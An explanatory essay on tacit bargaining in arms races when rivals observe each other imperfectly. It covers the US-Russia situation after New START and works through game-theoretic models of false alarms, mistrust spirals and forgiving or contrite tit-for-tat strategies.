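# Tacit bargaining in arms races when rivals cannot be sure what the other is building

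## What tacit bargaining over arms is

In tacit bargaining over arms, a state tries to influence what a rival builds by building or not building weapons of its own, without a treaty and sometimes without any talks. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. They have mostly used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of the difficulty is that neither state can simply count the other's weapons, so each acts on an intelligence estimate that may be wrong.

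The United States and Russia are in roughly this position now. New START, the treaty that capped their long-range nuclear forces, lapsed in February 2026, and they had stopped exchanging data under it about three years earlier. The last public counts, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, were 1,549 deployed Russian warheads in September 2022 and 1,419 American ones in March 2023. Both governments continued to say they were keeping to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to them for a year after the treaty lapsed. President Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but in a January 2026 interview quoted by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit), he said that if the treaty expired, it expired. The two men met again in November 2026, with China's Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *Trump,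 Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that the summit ended with "calls for fewer nuclear weapons", and EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reported that it produced no detailed arms-control agreement.

Suppose both governments are sincere, and each would rather not pay for a bigger arsenal as long as the other does not build one. Each must still judge whether the other is building, now without inspectors. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that estimates will become less precise and that American commanders, growing more cautious, will probably ask for more. Some of this caution appeared while the treaty was still in force, when the chair of the House Armed Services Committee wanted military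 planners to assume that Russia had broken the caps or soon would. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the State Department's finding concerned only inspections and meetings of the treaty's consultative commission.

In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) define tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to manipulate another state's policy choices "through its behavior" instead of through formal or informal diplomatic exchanges. It is tacit because the state communicates through actions, and it is bargaining rather than coercion because the state can get what it wants only if the other side cooperates to some degree. Bombing a rival's missile factory also changes what the rival builds, but it doesn't require the rival's consent. Downs and Rocke's own examples come from outside arms control: a retaliatory tariff, or a state at war that refrains from using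 chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

Tacit bargaining differs from formal negotiation in degree, since states nearly always talk as well as act. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, learned that Germany was about to buy a quarter more battleships than he had expected. The British cabinet sent a minister to Berlin to say that if Germany held to its original plan, Britain would hold to its own, and that otherwise Britain would build two ships for every extra German one. Germany did not accept. The economist Thomas Schelling tells the story in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage that Isegoria's *Don't speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026) reprints. Churchill wanted the Germans to take the British reaction into account when they planned their fleet, and Schelling stresses that he had no disarmament agreement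 in mind. Britain made the offer in words, but the offer carried weight because Britain could build the ships. It was also a threat, but it still counts as bargaining under Downs and Rocke's definition because Britain could not get a cheaper race unless Germany chose to cooperate.

A purer case is the physicist Richard Garwin's 1985 proposal, which Downs and Rocke cite. The United States would build 400 small single-warhead missiles while temporarily cutting its forces by half. It would send half its missile submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, pile 20 meters of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothball half its strategic bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cut would become permanent. Almost everything in the plan is easy to undo, and satellites can detect much of it, especially the earth on the silos.

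### Schelling's part

The idea of tacit bargaining is largely Schelling's. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he distinguished explicit bargaining from a tacit kind in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behavior, each aware that the other is doing the same. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he examined how well people can coordinate when they cannot communicate. He asked respondents where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York with no way of arranging it. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He concluded that people who cannot communicate can still converge if the situation offers something conspicuous to converge on.

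Schelling applied this to weapons in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from the same year. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or inspection rights. Schelling admitted that nobody could be sure the other side was complying. He thought both sides probably were, except perhaps for the most easily disguised tests, because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He also thought a complete halt was more likely to last than a selective one, since neither side would have to guess which yields or altitudes the other considered acceptable. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin in 1961, gave unilateral and tacit steps the same standing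 as negotiated ones.

Schelling saw a drawback in bargaining without a written treaty. If a treaty's wording is clear, the motives behind it can stay obscure, but without a treaty, a gesture fails unless the rival understands the motive. He imagined the United States shifting toward missile submarines because they survive attack well and so do not need to fire early. Soviet planners might notice only the additional submarines and miss the reason for the shift.

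### Three patterns of preference

Downs and Rocke state in a footnote that an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone. This requirement leaves open how either side views joint restraint, so quite different motives can lead to the same race.

Two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

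| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rivals A and B face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to arm. If B doesn't arm, A gets a payoff of 5 by arming and 3 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by not arming. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both arm and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if neither armed.

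Reordering the payoffs gives two other games. The next table shows A's payoff only.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arms alone | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column "both arm" beats "A holds back alone", so all three satisfy the requirement.

A state with assurance preferences does not want to get ahead and arms only if it thinks the other will. Let p be the probability A assigns to B arming. Holding back is then worth 5(1 − p) to A and arming is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so A holds back as long as p is below two-thirds. Two states that both like the status quo can still end up racing if each thinks the other is likely enough to arm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters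 eat well only if all of them cooperate. He argues that with no authority above states to enforce a common policy, even states that would all like to keep the status quo may end up worse off than they could be.

In deadlock, a state would rather both sides armed than both held back, perhaps because it expects to win the race or wants the weapons for use against somebody else. Its rival cannot persuade it to hold back by promising to do the same. Downs and Rocke note that the two rivals need not share a pattern, and one may be playing an assurance game while the other is in deadlock. All three patterns look much the same in satellite images, which show two states adding weapons.

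### Repeated play

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, rivals have nothing to bargain over, because each does better by arming whatever the other does. But states set arms budgets repeatedly, and if a state arms today, its rival may retaliate next year. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls the weight of such later consequences the "shadow of the future". According to the political scientist Fearon, the repeated prisoner's dilemma became a common model of arms racing after the Second World War, whereas Lewis Richardson's older equations had states reacting automatically rather than making choices.

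The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts relative to this period's. If each period is a year and δ = 0.95, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.95 today, a payoff of 1 in two years is worth about 0.90, and a payoff of 1 every year forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20.

Suppose both states follow a harsh rule: hold back until the other arms, then arm forever. Joint restraint is worth 3 × 20 = 60 to each. A state that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. In general, neither state gains by arming first if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which reduces to δ ≥ 1/2, so even fairly impatient governments could sustain restraint.

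### How observation fails

That result assumes that each state sees exactly what the other did. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list four reasons to doubt this assumption: rivals misrepresent what they are doing, intelligence is imperfect, observers misinterpret what they see, and governments do not fully control their own forces. Each state instead receives a signal, an estimate of the rival's forces that may differ from the truth because of random error, bias or delay.

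Random error scatters estimates on both sides of the truth. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the real figure. Suppose also, for illustration, that a state that arms adds two units of forces, a state that holds back adds none, and the observer treats any estimate above one unit as a buildup. A restrained rival will then appear to be arming 16 percent of the time (a false alarm), and a rival that is arming will appear restrained 16 percent of the time (a missed buildup). The observer can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher estimate before it reacts, but it will then miss more real buildups.

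Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Adding one unit of overestimation to the same example raises false alarms to 50 percent and lowers missed buildups to about 2 percent. More data does not remove bias; averaging four independent estimates, for example, halves only the random error. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, is a familiar example, and Schelling had no doubt that such beliefs led the United States to enlarge and improve its forces. Downs and Rocke built a bias into their simulation of an arms race because they thought assuming anything smaller would be "historically naive".

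Delay differs from inaccuracy, since a late estimate may still be accurate. The detection lag is the time it takes a rival to see a buildup. For each extra period of lag, a state that cheats gets a payoff of 5 instead of 1.

Random error alone removes most of the gain from restraint under the harsh rule. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.95 and the chance of a false alarm is 16 percent. In any period of joint restraint, both states read each other correctly with probability 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71 percent. Restraint therefore lasts 3.4 periods on average before a false alarm ends it for good, though neither state has cheated. The relationship is then worth about 26 to each state, compared with 60 under perfect observation and 20 if both had armed from the start.

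Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the signals are public. Both states see every estimate, so both know when an alarm has gone off and switch to arming together. The warhead counts that the United States and Russia used to exchange under New START were close to public signals. An American analyst's reading of a satellite image is a private signal, because Russia does not know what the analyst concluded. If the analyst mistakes maintenance work for new silos and the United States responds by arming, Russia sees a buildup with no visible cause and has to decide whether the United States is reacting to something or arming on its own initiative.

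## Inferring a rival's intentions from uncertain evidence

A count of a rival's weapons is evidence about its motives only to the extent that a hostile rival would have built different things from a peaceful one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much the evidence should change a state's beliefs. Suppose A's mistrust of B is 0.1, which means odds of 1 to 9 that B is hostile, and A then learns that B has opened a missile factory. A multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a hostile state would open such a factory divided by the probability that a peaceful one would. If hostile states are three times as likely to open one, the odds become 3 to 9 and A's mistrust rises to 0.25. If both kinds of state are equally likely to open one, A's mistrust stays at 0.1, even if A is certain that the factory exists.

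### When both kinds of rival would build the same things

In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Averch (1963) asked whether American officials could tell two situations apart. In the first, both superpowers want stable deterrence, meaning that each would always rather strike second than first. In the second, only the United States wants this, while the Soviet Union is secretly working toward superiority. Officials could look for evidence in Soviet forces, Soviet research and Soviet conduct in arms control talks, but Averch concluded that their information would be neither complete enough nor detailed enough to distinguish the two.

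His argument depends on the Soviet Union starting from behind. Its missiles burned liquid fuel, took a long time to fire and were poorly protected. A Soviet government that wanted only a secure deterrent would have to replace them, would do a great deal of weapons research, and might well build shelters in case the United States struck first. A government that wanted superiority would do all of this too. Its attitude to arms control would not reveal its aim either, because both kinds of government could willingly bargain away missiles they were about to replace, and even let inspectors watch.

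Averch found a partial exception in civil defense. A state cannot limit the damage from retaliation without shelters, so if shelters take longer to build than missiles, a state seeking superiority would have to break a limit on shelters early, while its rival still had time to respond. If shelters can be built quickly, the same state could keep to the limit for years and abandon it when its new missiles were ready. He also pointed out that the United States could be misread. If it guarded against the worse case by slowly adding missiles, the weaker Soviet side could see that as an attempt to stay ahead.

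Averch deduced this from five assumptions, among them that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union knew more about American forces than the United States knew about Soviet ones. He did not examine intelligence files, so the study does not show that analysts of the time failed to tell the cases apart. The conclusion is also weaker for a state that is already ahead, since such a state cannot explain a buildup as catching up. He advised looking for evidence that would distinguish the two motives. For instance, the United States could propose a series of agreements that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and study the pattern of refusals.

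### A model with false alarms

Averch's difficulty would remain even if each side saw the other's forces perfectly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, add errors of observation and distinguish three things that people often confuse. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the rival does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has observed, or about how much it currently trusts you. They illustrate misunderstanding with the Chinese defense minister's 2022 statement that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. Americans took this as an escalation, while the Chinese side maintained that it had only restated the status quo.

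In their model, each state is either peaceful or hostile. A hostile state always arms. A peaceful state has assurance preferences: it gets 1 if both hold back, 0 if both arm, g if it arms alone and −l if it holds back alone, where g < 1 and l > 0. The assurance payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) fit this pattern when rescaled, with g = 0.5 and l = 0.25.

Suppose first that both states choose at the same moment, and that each has mistrust μ of the other. If a peaceful rival would hold back, then holding back is worth (1 − μ) − μl and arming is worth (1 − μ)g. A peaceful state therefore holds back as long as

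μ ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)).

With l = 0.25 the cutoff is two-thirds, as before. If being caught unarmed is much worse, say l = 1, the cutoff falls to one-third. Both states can hold back only if each one's mistrust of the other is below the cutoff. With a cutoff of one-third, if everyone knows that A is peaceful but A's mistrust of B is 0.5, A arms, and B arms because it expects A to. Even when mistrust is low, two peaceful states can fall into the self-fulfilling race described earlier.

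Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the states move in turn. A chooses, B receives a signal of A's choice, and B chooses. If A arms, B always sees it, so this model has no missed buildups. If A holds back, B gets a false alarm with probability π. When a peaceful A would hold back, an alarm raises B's mistrust of A from μ to

1 / (1 + π(1 − μ)/μ).

B compares this number with the same cutoff as before, 1/(1 + l/(1 − g)), and arms if its mistrust is higher.

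A has to think ahead. If B is going to arm after an alarm, A gets 1 from holding back only when B is peaceful and also reads A correctly. Otherwise it gets −l. If A arms, B sees it and arms too, so A gets 0 for certain. A is willing to hold back if its own mistrust of B is below

1 / (1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l))).

Play is peaceful if A holds back and B ignores alarms, escalatory if A holds back and B arms after an alarm, and conflictual if A arms at the start. For some values, the states randomize. Moving in turn helps when false alarms are rare (π < g/(1 + l)). A then gains nothing by arming first, because B will see it and respond. The self-fulfilling outcome in which two peaceful states both arm also disappears, provided A's mistrust is below its cutoff.

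### Why a better detector can cause more clashes

If prior mistrust is 0.1 on both sides, g = 0.5 and l = 1, B arms when its mistrust exceeds one-third. Of 1,000 possible rivals, 100 are hostile, and all of them set off the alarm. A detector with π = 0.1 also gives false alarms for 90 of the 900 peaceful rivals, so 100 of the 190 alarms come from hostile states. An alarm therefore raises B's mistrust to 0.53, and B arms. With a worse detector, at π = 0.3, there are 270 false alarms, so an alarm raises B's mistrust to only 0.27, and B ignores it. Two peaceful states clash 10 percent of the time with the better detector and never with the worse one.

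This holds only if A is willing to hold back in both cases. It is, because its actual mistrust is 0.1, below its cutoffs of 0.44 at π = 0.1 and 0.29 at π = 0.3. Each outcome is also the only equilibrium at its value of π, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither state would want to depart from. The table gives results for a wider range of detectors. The payoffs are what a peaceful A and a peaceful B can expect before either knows whether the other is peaceful.

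| π | B's mistrust after an alarm | B's response | Chance that two peaceful states clash | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | arms | 2% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | arms | 10% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | arms | 20% | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | ignores it | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | ignores it | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The risk of a clash rises with π until π reaches 2/9, about 0.22, and then falls to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the "so-so signals are worst" effect and credit it to Fearon, who emphasized it in a 2020 working paper on coups, police shootings and nuclear war. A middling detector is the most dangerous because it raises false alarms fairly often and B still believes them. A very good detector seldom raises false alarms, and B ignores the alarms of a very bad one. But very bad detectors create a different danger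 when π is above 4/9, where there is a second equilibrium in which A arms at the start because it expects B to act on alarms, and B acts on them because it expects A to arm.

I would not read the table as a case for B to blind itself. B's own payoff falls from 0.86 to 0.80 when π rises from 0.1 to 0.3, because a B that ignores alarms is caught unarmed by the one rival in ten that is hostile.

A gains from the change because B no longer arms against it by mistake. A perfect detector would be better than either, with payoffs of 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B.

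The result also depends on A preferring peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze a second game in which everyone knows that A would most like to arm while B holds back, though A still prefers both holding back to both arming. If A never armed, B would ignore every alarm, and A would then gain by arming. So A arms just often enough to make B indifferent between responding to an alarm and ignoring it. With B's payoffs unchanged, A arms with probability π/(π + 2), or about 5 percent of the time at π = 0.1 and 13 percent at π = 0.3. B also responds to a larger share of alarms as π rises, so a worse detector leads to more arming on both sides when A is this sort of rival. Fearon had found another harm from poor monitoring in a 2011 model where the states know each other's motives. Each state builds until its rival could not win a war by secretly adding weapons, and worse monitoring means both must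 build more before they can stop.

### Public and private false alarms

Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the game to test whether rivals who watch each other for decades will correct an early mistake. A and B take turns moving first. The authors assume that each state's type stays fixed and that false alarms occur independently in each period. They also assume that governments care only about the current period, so neither holds back now to build trust for later.

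If signals are public, two peaceful states end up at peace. Suppose π is again 0.1 and B gets a false alarm in the first period. B's mistrust of A jumps to 0.53, above 0.44, the highest level at which a state moving first will hold back, so B arms when its turn comes. Because A knows about the false alarm, it expects B to arm whether B is peaceful or hostile. A's mistrust of B therefore stays at 0.1, and A holds back again in the third period. B reads this correctly nine times out of ten. When it does, it knows that A is peaceful, because hostile states never hold back in this model. B then holds back on its own turns until A has read it correctly too. Further false alarms can delay this, but the probability of peace approaches 1.

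The model's assumption that hostile states never show restraint matters a great deal, and the Soviet Union as Averch describes it would violate that assumption. If a hostile state imitates a peaceful one half the time, B's mistrust falls from 0.1 to only about 0.05 when B correctly observes restraint, rather than to zero as in the model.

Private signals can produce a permanent conflict, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a trap. Suppose π, the chance of a false alarm in each period, is 0.05, so the detector is more accurate than before. B gets a false alarm in the first period and arms in the second. A detects signs that B is arming but cannot tell whether B is hostile, B is peaceful and misread A, or A is misreading B. The chance of at least one false alarm in two periods, 1 − (1 − π)², replaces π in the updating formula, and A's mistrust rises to 0.53. This exceeds the cutoff, which is now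 0.47, so A arms in the third period. B learns nothing from A's arming, because by then even a peaceful A would arm. Neither state's beliefs ever change again, and both arm forever.

At π = 0.1, the same opening mistake does not lead to permanent conflict. A's mistrust reaches only 0.37, because false alarms are common enough to be a plausible excuse for B, so A is willing to hold back again. With these payoffs, an opening false alarm guarantees permanent conflict only if π is below about 0.066. Permanent conflict also requires the mistake to come at the very start. If B reads A's first move correctly, it knows A is peaceful and can keep holding back on its turns until A reads it correctly too. So at π = 0.05, two peaceful states have a 5 percent chance of ending up in permanent conflict.

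In the last variant, signals are still private, but each government remembers only what its rival last appeared to do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to represent successive generations who know the current state of a relationship much better than its history. A false alarm now starts a spiral, a run of conflict that outlasts the original mistake but eventually ends. After n periods, any one of n false alarms could have started the conflict, so as n grows, being in conflict becomes weaker evidence that the rival is hostile. Eventually mistrust falls below the cutoff and whoever moves first tries restraint, until another false alarm starts the next spiral. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to Colombia's civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives, which broke out repeatedly from 1851 and ended in a 1957 power-sharing agreement that hard-liners on both sides helped bring about.

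With the same payoffs, the model gives these results for two peaceful states:

| False-alarm probability | Periods between fresh starts | Share of periods in which at least one state arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 14.5% |
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer cuts the share of time spent in conflict by only about 60 percent, and no further improvement in detection lowers that share below 5.7 percent. Spirals start less often, but each one lasts longer because an alarm from a good detector is much stronger evidence against the rival. The exact timetable of fresh starts is artificial because it requires both governments to count periods from the same starting point. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Wolitzky dropped that requirement and still found cycles, though irregular ones.

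### How much conflict is a mistake?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who put the spiral model into game-theoretic form, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In the model in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, states receive noisy signals of each other's type and then choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Misleading signals can lead two peaceful states into conflict, which he calls a tragic spiral. But he expected such spirals to be "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves", because states are more likely to converge on correct beliefs than incorrect ones.

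The results of the one-shot game with false alarms are much as Kydd would predict. When the false-alarm rate π is 0.1, 90 of every 190 alarms, or 47 percent, are raised against peaceful states. At π = 0.01 the share falls to 9 of every 109, or 8 percent, and it approaches zero as detection improves.

With one-period memory, the share of conflict that occurs between two peaceful states does not go to zero as false alarms become rare. If each state has a 10 percent chance of being hostile, 81 percent of pairs consist of two peaceful states, and in the other 19 percent at least one state arms in every period. Combined with the table above, these figures put conflict between two peaceful states at 38 percent of all conflict when π = 0.1, and a little under a fifth when false alarms have almost vanished. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that Kydd's prediction fails when the game goes on indefinitely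 and memory is short.

That disagreement depends on the assumption that states have short memories. When states remember everything, the chance of falling into a trap equals the chance of a false alarm at the start, and it shrinks as detection improves, as Kydd would expect. Governments keep archives and employ people to read them, so a memory of one period is clearly too short. But an archive records what a government saw, and explaining how the conflict began would require knowing what its rival saw.

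Kydd also showed that peaceful states can sometimes escape high mistrust by taking a risk early. In his two-round reassurance game, a state that holds back in the first round may suffer a loss, but it learns whether its rival is hostile and can act on that in the second. With g = 0.5, l = 1, perfect observation and equal weight on both rounds, a peaceful state is willing to hold back in the first round at any mistrust up to 0.6, compared with one-third in a single-round game. This works only if a hostile state would not also hold back. A hostile state that values the second round enough might do so to win its rival's trust, much as Averch feared the Soviet Union would.

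Rivals could therefore do more than build better detectors. They could tell each other what they think they have seen, which would make private signals more like public ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that reducing misunderstanding in this way may be among the most important things international organizations do. But a rival has to believe what it hears, a problem that Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have modeled. Rivals could also try to reduce mistrust itself. In the short-memory example with near-perfect detection, two peaceful states are in conflict 5.7 percent of the time if prior mistrust is 0.1, and about 1 percent of the time if it is 0.02.

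## Matching a rival's buildup in full or in part

A state that cannot tell what its rival wants can still decide in advance how to respond to what it sees. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, or full matching. A state following it holds back in the first period and then does whatever its rival appeared to do in the previous period. Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Academics and hobbyists submitted programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that A and B face, and tit-for-tat won both times. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of the second tournament's 63 programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63 percent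 of the runs, so it was the most likely winner, but different random numbers could have produced a different result.

Every program in Axelrod's tournaments saw exactly what its opponent had done. Rival states do not, and tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes.

### How one false alarm echoes

Suppose A and B both follow tit-for-tat and both hold back in year 1, but A gets a false alarm about B.

| Year | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
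|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back, but thinks B armed | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | arms | holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | holds back | arms | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | arms | holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | holds back | arms | 0 | 5 |

In year 2, A retaliates for a buildup that never happened. B still holds back because it saw A hold back in year 1. In year 3, B retaliates for A's arming, while A has seen B hold back and does the same. They keep alternating, each copying the other's last move, and average 2.5 a year instead of 3. Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls such exchanges vendettas.

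Only another error can end the alternation. If B fails to notice A's buildup in year 4, both hold back from year 5 until another error occurs. If A instead gets a second false alarm in year 4, both arm from year 5 until one of them misses the other's buildup, and then they return to alternating.

When false alarms and missed buildups are equally likely, A and B eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the payoff table, so each averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25. This average doesn't depend on the error rate, because rarer errors start fewer cycles of retaliation but also end fewer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, concluded that the performance of tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

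This applies to the very long run. With an error rate of 1 percent, the first false alarm comes after about 50 years on average, and a government with a discount factor of 0.95 gives little weight to anything that far off. Starting from joint restraint, tit-for-tat is worth about 57 to each state over the whole future, compared with 60 if nobody ever made a mistake. At the 16 percent error rate used earlier, it is worth about 47, compared with 26 under the rule of arming forever after one alarm.

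The balance between the two kinds of error matters more than their frequency. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give a general formula. If false alarms are ρ times as likely as missed buildups, two tit-for-tat players with these payoffs average

(3 + 5ρ + ρ²) / (1 + ρ)².

The average payoff is 2.25 when ρ = 1. It falls to 1.69 when false alarms are three times as common as missed buildups, and rises to 2.69 when they are a third as common. In the earlier example of an observer who overestimates by one unit, false alarms occurred 50 percent of the time and missed buildups about 2 percent, so ρ is about 22 and each state's average payoff is 1.13, compared with 1 under permanent arming. Two tit-for-tat states whose intelligence agencies lean toward the worst case would therefore lose nearly everything they could gain from restraint, even if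 both governments wanted it.

Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found the same asymmetry in simulations. Errors in the hostile direction set off out-of-step retaliation or permanent defection among strategies that retaliate readily. Errors in the friendly direction helped forgiving strategies escape such conflicts but also left them open to exploitation.

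### Forgiving some apparent buildups

Molander proposes adding some unconditional generosity. A generous state always answers restraint with restraint, but when it sees a buildup, it does not retaliate with probability q. After a false alarm, the state whose turn it is to retaliate therefore has a probability q each year of holding back, which ends the cycle of retaliation.

A state that forgives too often invites its rival to arm. Suppose observation is perfect and the rival is patient enough to weigh all periods about equally. If the rival arms once against a restrained state and then returns to holding back, it gains 2 in the first year (5 instead of 3). In the second year it loses 3 (0 instead of 3) unless the other state forgives it, which happens with probability q. The rival gains nothing on average from arming once if the expected loss, 3(1 − q), is at least 2, so q can be at most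 one-third. A rival that armed every year would get 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, for an average of 1 + 4q, which stays below 3 as long as q is under one-half. Molander's general formula takes the lower of these two limits, which here is one-third.

If two states each forgive one apparent buildup in three, their long-run average payoff is 2.98 when both kinds of error occur 1 percent of the time and 2.77 when both occur 16 percent of the time. Bias also hurts them less than it hurts states playing tit-for-tat. With 50 percent false alarms and 2 percent missed buildups, they average 2.27, twice the average under tit-for-tat.

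But the one-third limit assumes that errors are rare. An error-prone state sometimes punishes restraint by mistake and overlooks real buildups, so its rival gains less from restraint. If each error occurs with probability ε, a patient rival does better by arming every other year unless q is at most (1 − 5ε)/(3 − 5ε). The next table shows how quickly this limit on forgiveness falls as ε rises.

| Probability of each error | Most forgiveness a state can safely offer | Average payoff when both states offer it |
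|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 2.98 |
| 5% | 27% | 2.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.73 |
| 16% | 9% | 2.47 |
| 20% | 0% | 2.25 |

A state that kept forgiving one time in three at a 16 percent error rate would average 2.11 against a rival that armed every other year, while the rival would average 2.95. Molander's conclusion that generosity carries no risk of exploitation holds when intelligence is good. When intelligence is poor, states most need to forgive, but they can do so least often without being exploited.

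The figure of one-third also appeared in a computer experiment by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe. Nowak and Sigmund started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, all equally common, and let strategies with higher payoffs spread. Strategies that nearly always defected took over at first. Near-tit-for-tat then replaced them, and much later the strategy closest to forgiving one time in three replaced everything else. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that the same thing can happen with only three strategies, provided the generous one does not forgive too much. In both cases the generous strategy won only after tit-for-tat had removed the opponents that would have exploited it, and a state with one or two rivals cannot count on anyone else to do this.

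### Contrition

A state that arms by mistake can also keep the mistake from setting off a cycle of retaliation. Under contrite tit-for-tat, it accepts its rival's retaliation without answering it. Suppose a military service in state A starts a program that A's leaders never approved. State B arms in response the next year, A does not retaliate, and both hold back in the third year. A still retaliates if B arms without provocation, so B cannot exploit the rule.

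Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared this repair with two others, using tournaments, simulations in which successful strategies spread, and mathematical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Signorino also found that contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers, whether it faced copies of itself or a mixture of strategies.

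The third candidate, Pavlov, changes its choice whenever its last payoff was low. Two Pavlov players can recover from an accident. If A arms alone by mistake, A gets a high payoff and arms again, while B gets a low one and switches to arming. Both then get 1, a low payoff, and return to restraint. However, a rival that always arms can catch a Pavlov player unarmed every second year and average 3, as much as it would get from mutual restraint. Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust.

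The noise in Wu and Axelrod's study consists of errors in carrying out a choice. A player that defects by accident knows it has done so, and contrition depends on that knowledge. After a private false alarm, neither state sees a reason for contrition, so they alternate defections as they would under ordinary tit-for-tat. Contrition therefore works better for unauthorized programs and botched orders than for private false alarms, unless the state that misread its rival discovers the mistake before the rival retaliates.

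### What the tournaments can settle

*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a tournament in which noise interfered with monitoring. The effective strategies were generally generous, cooperating more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat performed rather poorly. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber), people also did well by letting a first defection pass.

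Knight and colleagues added noise to Axelrod's second tournament by giving every move a 1 percent chance of flipping. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat, which cooperated 70 percent of the time, lost first place to a program that cooperated 61 percent of the time. Strategies that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better, nearly the reverse of what Bendor and colleagues found.

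Different opponents probably account for much of the disagreement. The entrants in Axelrod's tournament were not expecting noise, and many built programs to get along with tit-for-tat, so noise may have left many of the programs open to exploitation. As Knight and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is somewhat unfair to those entrants, who would probably have added ways of correcting errors if the rules had included noise. Otto Borufsen's program did have such features. It behaved much like tit-for-tat but could break out of alternating retaliation, and it finished tenth under noise, ahead of tit-for-tat. In the larger tournament in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), which had 5 percent noise, the top strategy was also designed with noise in mind.

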